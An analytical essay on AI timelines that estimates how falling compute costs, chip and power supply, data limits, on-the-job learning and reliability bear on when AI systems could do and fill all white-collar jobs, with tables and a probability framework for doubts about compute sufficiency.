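*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that better chips and algorithms together cut the cost of running an AI workload at a fixed level of ability by at least a factor of four each year. At that rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

Some of the gain comes from chip designs that suit AI agents. An agent repeatedly rereads a long record of its own work, so the speed of moving data through memory can matter as much as the speed of arithmetic. NVIDIA reports that a megawatt of its GB300 chips can run 61,400 coding agents at once, about 24 times as many as a megawatt of its older H200 chips. The comparison probably exaggerates the gain, because NVIDIA tuned the GB300 set-up itself while the benchmark's staff built the one for the H200, according to Artificial Analysis' *First results from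 AA-AgentPerf* (2026). The power figure also leaves out cooling and networking. Still, Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew 2.6-fold.

Larger models have the opposite effect. A model trained with 100 times as much compute would normally have ten times as many parameters and so need ten times as much arithmetic for each token.

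Longer tasks also seem to take more tokens per hour of human work. Epoch AI assumed at most 1 million tokens an hour, but one-week tasks take billions by the AI Security Institute's figures. Even 1 billion tokens for a 40-hour week is 25 million an hour. Many of those tokens may be text that the agent rereads, which takes less compute than writing new text. Some work takes far fewer tokens than the amount of thinking a person does would suggest, as when GPT-5 translates a document.

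The compute needed also depends on how much text a model keeps in view. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how fast about 40% of the world's AI computing power could run Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model roughly as capable as GPT-5. With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, the chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second. With 128,000 tokens of input, they could generate only 500 million. Chips running AI employees that had to keep months of correspondence in view would be at the low end of this range.

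The chips that could run digital workers have other uses too. Developers need chips for research, and Meta uses many of its own to choose what people see on Instagram. AI companies might assign their first digital workers to AI research, where even a few million would far outnumber the roughly 10,000 people employed at the leading companies. Demand for AI output is already growing about tenfold a year, while Epoch AI estimated in May that capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year.

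### Capable of every job before it can fill them all

Suppose that at the end of 2029 a developer finishes a system that can do every white-collar job. The table assumes a world stock of 50 million H100 equivalents now, growing 2.5-fold a year, with half of it running digital workers. The last two columns show how long after 2029 it would take to reach 1 billion digital workers.

| Compute per hour of work, compared with GPT-5 | Workers at the end of 2029 | Wait if only the chip stock grows | Wait if running costs also fall threefold a year |
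|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 5.7 billion | None | None |
| 10 times | 570 million | 0.6 years | 0.3 years |
| 100 times | 57 million | 3.1 years | 1.4 years |
| 1,000 times | 5.7 million | 5.6 years | 2.6 years |

The 100-fold case is plausible. It requires a model with ten times as many active parameters that uses ten times as many tokens for each hour of work. The system could then do any office job in the world, but there would be enough chips to fill only about one in 17 of them. If growth in the chip stock had slowed to 1.5-fold a year by then, and the compute needed for each hour of work didn't fall, it would take about seven years to have enough chips to fill them all.

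A shortage of power could make the wait longer. OpenAI's data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to run the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100 chips. At that rate, running a billion workers would take about 75 gigawatts if each needed as much compute as GPT-5, compared with the tens of gigawatts that AI already uses worldwide. If each needed 100 times as much compute, they would take 7,500 gigawatts, about 16 times the average output of all US power stations in 2023. Nobody could supply that much within a few years, so most of the improvement would then have to come from more efficient chips and models.

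The wait also depends on how well investors anticipate the system. A training run takes months, but a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, and new power stations can take three to five. If a better training method produced the system unexpectedly, employers could run it only on chips that companies had ordered for other reasons.

In a chip shortage, employers would bid the price of AI work up towards the wages of the people they wanted to replace. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 could do an hour of debugging for $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for a software engineer. Employers replacing the best-paid staff could bid the most. Since full replacement also depends on cost, the system might fully replace lawyers years before it replaced clerks, even if it could do both jobs equally well.

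## What if more compute is not sufficient?

Every distance calculated so far depends on the sufficiency assumption. How plausible that assumption is depends on how much it allows methods to change as compute grows.

The strong form of the assumption is that developers only need to train larger models with the methods they already have. Cotra's anchors and the Direct Approach depend on this form because they estimate how much compute the algorithms of 2020 or 2022 would require. The weak form also allows for better training methods and new data, arriving at about the usual rate. Forecasts that extend a measured trend depend only on the weak form, since the trend already includes past improvements.

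Some people reject both forms. According to *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, language models have made no progress on six basic problems: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models generalise far worse than people, and that AI was moving from an age of scaling to an age of research.

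It isn't always clear whether an advance is ordinary progress or a new idea. *Will scaling work?* (2023), by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, is a debate between an invented believer and an invented sceptic, who objects that nobody has used reinforcement learning to increase a model's underlying abilities. OpenAI's reasoning models appeared the next year. If they were a new idea, the strong form had already failed by then, but if they were ordinary progress, the weak form had passed a test.

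### Learning on the job

Patel's main objection is that models don't improve with practice as employees do. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (June 2025), he described spending more than a hundred hours on AI tools that rewrite transcripts, pick out clips and help draft essays. He rated the models five out of ten. A new employee at that level would get better, but a model that learns his preferences during a session loses them when it ends. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one written notes. He thought that if AI progress had stopped that month, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared.

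In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel added that developers were paying to train models in web browsing and Excel, which would be pointless if models could soon learn such skills on their own. He also described a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel replied that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that nobody would build a training pipeline for every small task in every job.

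Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gave the best reply, in a comment on the June essay. He thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing what went well and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning could do the same. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but Greenblatt sees these as differences of degree, and both are shrinking. He also doubted that a lack of learning was usually what limited models. On software tasks, models still did worse than people given only three hours, which is little time to learn on the job.

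Developers may also avoid the problem by keeping a model's whole work history in its input. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes the hope that if employees need six months to become productive, a model might simply reread six months of records. Patel estimates elsewhere that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At that rate, six months of work, or 1,000 hours, would produce 2 million words, or about 2.7 million tokens. Epoch AI estimates that a 128,000-token input, roughly a twentieth of that length, already cuts Kimi K2.6's output 40-fold compared with short inputs. The approach might therefore work but still be too expensive for most jobs.

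Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* reports that in late 2026 agents still learn from experience mainly through text notes that software loads back into their context, and that the notes are often irrelevant. Patel says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but can't be his video editor. If effective compute grew 15-fold a year, it rose about 50-fold between his earlier complaint and this one. Nobody has measured how much closer that growth brought models to learning as an employee does.

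### Skills that nobody measures

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Ege Erdil (2025), then at Epoch AI, objected to the trends themselves. He argued that no benchmark captures the ability to automate remote work, so forecasters extrapolate from a vague sense of how impressive AI is. He also relied on Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers often struggle with what people find easy. AI's advantage is largest on tasks that evolution didn't shape the brain to do. By his figures, computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at online research that takes many steps.

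Models have had little training in many of these abilities and have rarely been tested on them. Mechanize, a company Erdil co-founded, pointed out that nobody could have trained GPT-4 on the text available in 1980, however much compute they had. Patel applied this point to computer use, noting that the internet holds a vast amount of writing but few recordings of people working at their screens. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that the tasks METR uses to test models averaged 3.2 out of 16 on METR's own messiness scale, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

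Erdil doesn't reject the weak form. He expected AI to automate all remote work eventually, once developers had far more compute and real-world data. His median estimate was about 20 years, with a 30% chance within ten. His argument is mainly a reason to expect a longer capability distance than the benchmarks suggest.

Matthew Barnett, who helped develop the Direct Approach, took the other side in a debate with Erdil. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, he pointed out that AI had advanced quickly in games, language and mathematics once developers applied enough scale, and he expected the same of agency, the ability to pursue a goal independently. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* gives an older example. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne predicted that automation would depend on programmers planning for every contingency, and later methods proved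 them wrong. But this example supports the weak form better than the strong one, because the methods had to change first.

Vision is a good test of Barnett's view, since people find it easy and developers have worked on it for years. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classifies 8,573 failures from 24 models on visual reasoning tasks by cause. Misperceiving the image accounts for 53% of them, and faulty abstract reasoning for only 5%. When five or more models failed the same task, a median of 80% of them failed for the same reason. This suggests that the models share a weakness in their training data or design, but doesn't show which.

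Newer models are improving unevenly. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), eight models left 16% of 2,876 visual questions unsolved after three attempts each. GPT-6 Astra, added later, had the sole top score in 11 of the 21 abilities tested but trailed another model in colour perception.

### Results that come slowly or only once

Podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argues in a June 2026 essay that reinforcement learning needs tasks that a model can repeat under identical conditions, as well as a score for each attempt. A thousand agents can attempt the same programming problem, each with its own copy of the code, but Amazon would block them if they all tested its checkout page. Patel thinks this partly explains why models have improved more slowly at computer use than at programming, even though it is easy to check whether an order went through.

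Developers can build copies of websites, and AI that programs well can help, but nobody can build a copy of a court case or an election. A company with 10,000 agents advising different businesses might get 10,000 results, but only once a year. The businesses would also differ in so many ways that it would be hard to tell which advice had helped.

AI companies are betting that they won't need such data, because a model that practises on millions of checkable tasks will learn general problem-solving. There is some precedent. Patel notes that researchers invented the transformer for translation and found that it could write text and generate images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple code, and people now use these models in many fields.

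It is uncertain how far the bet will succeed. Pathways AI judged in August 2026 that great efforts to extend reinforcement learning beyond checkable tasks had not yet produced huge gains, and that models still had worse judgment than an intern in many parts of software engineering. More encouragingly, METR found in November that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks.

Reinforcement learning also has no public scaling law like the one for pretraining. In December 2025 Patel cited an estimate by Toby Ord that total reinforcement learning compute might have to grow a millionfold to give a gain comparable to one GPT generation. The rapid progress since then makes that figure look too pessimistic for mathematics and programming, but it is weaker evidence about work whose results take a long time to appear.

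### Running out of data

Bengio and colleagues estimate that the public internet holds about 1e13 tokens of high-quality text, and that training datasets are already approaching this size. If the Claude Opus 4 models trained on 2.7e13 tokens, as Nesov guesses, an efficient run with 10,000 times the compute would need 100 times as many, or 2.7e15, which is 270 times Bengio and colleagues' estimate.

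The problem is smaller under the weak form. If better algorithms supplied 1.6 of those four orders of magnitude, physical compute would grow only about 250-fold and the training text needed about 16-fold, to around 40 times the public stock. Developers can also train on the same text more than once or use other kinds of data. Bengio and colleagues estimate that 1e15 to 1e16 tokens of video are available, although a frame of video carries less meaning than a paragraph.

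Models can generate training data too. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. In strategic planning or creative writing, errors may accumulate as each generation of models trains on the previous generation's output.

So far, a general shortage of text hasn't stopped progress. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster during 2026, which would be surprising if usable data had run out. Patel says the main improvements in public pretraining datasets came from better filtering and synthetic data, which AI researchers can produce without expertise in other fields.

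Later training, by contrast, relies on human experts. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel describes companies hiring hundreds of them for each skill, including people who turn old documents into polished Word files. A person takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. If models keep needing this much help, the main constraint on automating white-collar work will be a shortage of specialised examples, which more chips won't supply.

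### Abilities that arrived anyway

Mathematics is the strongest evidence for the weak form. Patel (2026) traces AI's progress in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. In 2023 a leading model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 it could barely solve any problems from a school competition. In 2025 AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 it took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November.

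Many people had thought such results would need a kind of creativity that language models lacked. Ord still sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either. An ability that seems necessary for a job may turn out to be unnecessary, and this could also be true of the ability to learn on the job.

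People have also been wrong about which capabilities would be enough to automate white-collar work. In December 2025 Patel said that if he had seen Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of knowledge work. Models had gained general understanding, the ability to learn from a few examples, and the ability to reason. Each had once looked like the last obstacle, but models still couldn't do most jobs. Mathematics is also unusually well suited to AI, because a computer can check a proof.

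Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, but he hasn't concluded that larger versions of today's models will be enough. He expects AI to automate AI research and find the missing methods quickly, an idea he had called very implausible less than a year earlier. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) agrees that AI will soon be superhuman at the engineering and will make experiments much easier, but doubts that this will make models very different in nature. If Patel is right, a missing idea might delay full white-collar replacement by only a few years.

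### Consistency on easy questions

Unreliability is one of the problems that scaling supposedly hasn't reduced. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested reliability with 544 questions that most people can answer. One shows a photograph and asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the researchers asked a model each question several times.

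The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and all four variants. With four chances, they scored 100%. So the best models nearly always have the ability to answer these questions but don't always use it. That looks more like a weakness that better training could fix than one that requires a new idea.

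Visual questions produced 73% of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped far less on them than on text questions. More inference compute is therefore a poor remedy for these errors. Larger training runs or better image data might help more, but the exam doesn't test that.

The 86% comes from questions built around known model failures. Kelly and colleagues started each group with a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, and they favoured failures that would look absurd. An ordinary sample of simple office tasks would probably produce fewer errors. But an employer can't rely on a system to read invoices unattended if it occasionally misreads one for no obvious reason.

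### Putting the doubt into an estimate

A forecaster who isn't sure that compute is sufficient needs two separate estimates: the probability that it is, and a distribution of distances that applies only if it is. Then

chance of reaching the milestone within a distance = chance that compute is sufficient × chance that the distance is that short, if it is sufficient

Suppose the chance of sufficiency is 70%. This figure and the distribution in the table are illustrative.

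| Increase in effective compute, in orders of magnitude | Chance it is enough, if compute is sufficient | Overall chance | Chance that compute is sufficient, if the milestone still hasn't arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 17.5% | 64% |
| 4 | 50% | 35% | 54% |
| 6 | 75% | 52.5% | 37% |
| 8 | 90% | 63% | 19% |

The median distance is four orders of magnitude if compute is sufficient. Omitting that condition would be misleading, because four orders give only a 35% overall chance of success. The overall chance reaches 50% at about 5.7 orders. If the chance of sufficiency were below 50%, there would be no overall median, because no amount of compute would give even odds of success. An average distance is never meaningful here, because some of the possible distances are infinite.

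The last column shows how the forecaster should update. If developers increased effective compute by four orders of magnitude without reaching the milestone or finding a fundamentally new method, that would rule out half of the cases in which more compute is sufficient. The probability that it is sufficient would then fall from 70% to 0.35 ÷ (0.35 + 0.30), or 54%.

AI could still do the work in the other 30% of cases, but someone would first have to find a new method. The lifetime anchor is one reason to think that method might need much less compute. A forecast of dates should therefore include both possibilities. If there were a 60% chance of full replacement by 2035 when compute is sufficient and a 20% chance when it isn't, the overall chance would be 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20%, or 48%. If automated research raised the 20% to 50%, the overall chance would be 57%.

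The probability also depends on which form of the assumption is meant. In 2023 Patel gave a 70% chance that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware would together produce AGI by 2040, and a 30% chance that the sceptic was right. That estimate is for the weak form, with a deadline. The strong form can be no more likely than the weak one, because if larger models are enough without new methods, they are also enough with them.

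### Evidence that would change the probability

Most benchmark gains are weak evidence about sufficiency, because developers may have trained for the test. More useful evidence would come from tasks that nobody prepared a model for:

- Learning something new. Patel suggests measuring how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen. Another of his tests is whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Steady improvement with scale on such tests would support the assumption.
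- Improving in a job. An employer could compare an agent's work in its first and sixth months, using the same underlying model. If larger models improved more over that time, without special training for the job, Patel's main objection would lose much of its force.
- Needing fewer examples. If developers still have to hire hundreds of experts for each new skill after another hundredfold increase in effective compute, that would count against both forms.
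- Seeing reliably. If larger models stopped making the shared visual errors without targeted training, the cause was probably scale. If only a new design removed them, the strong form would be wrong about vision.
- Earning more per chip. In 2025 Erdil estimated that AI brought in about $10,000 a year for each H100 equivalent, a figure that had hardly changed since ChatGPT's release. A large, lasting rise would suggest that models were taking over more valuable work, although a chip shortage could also raise prices.
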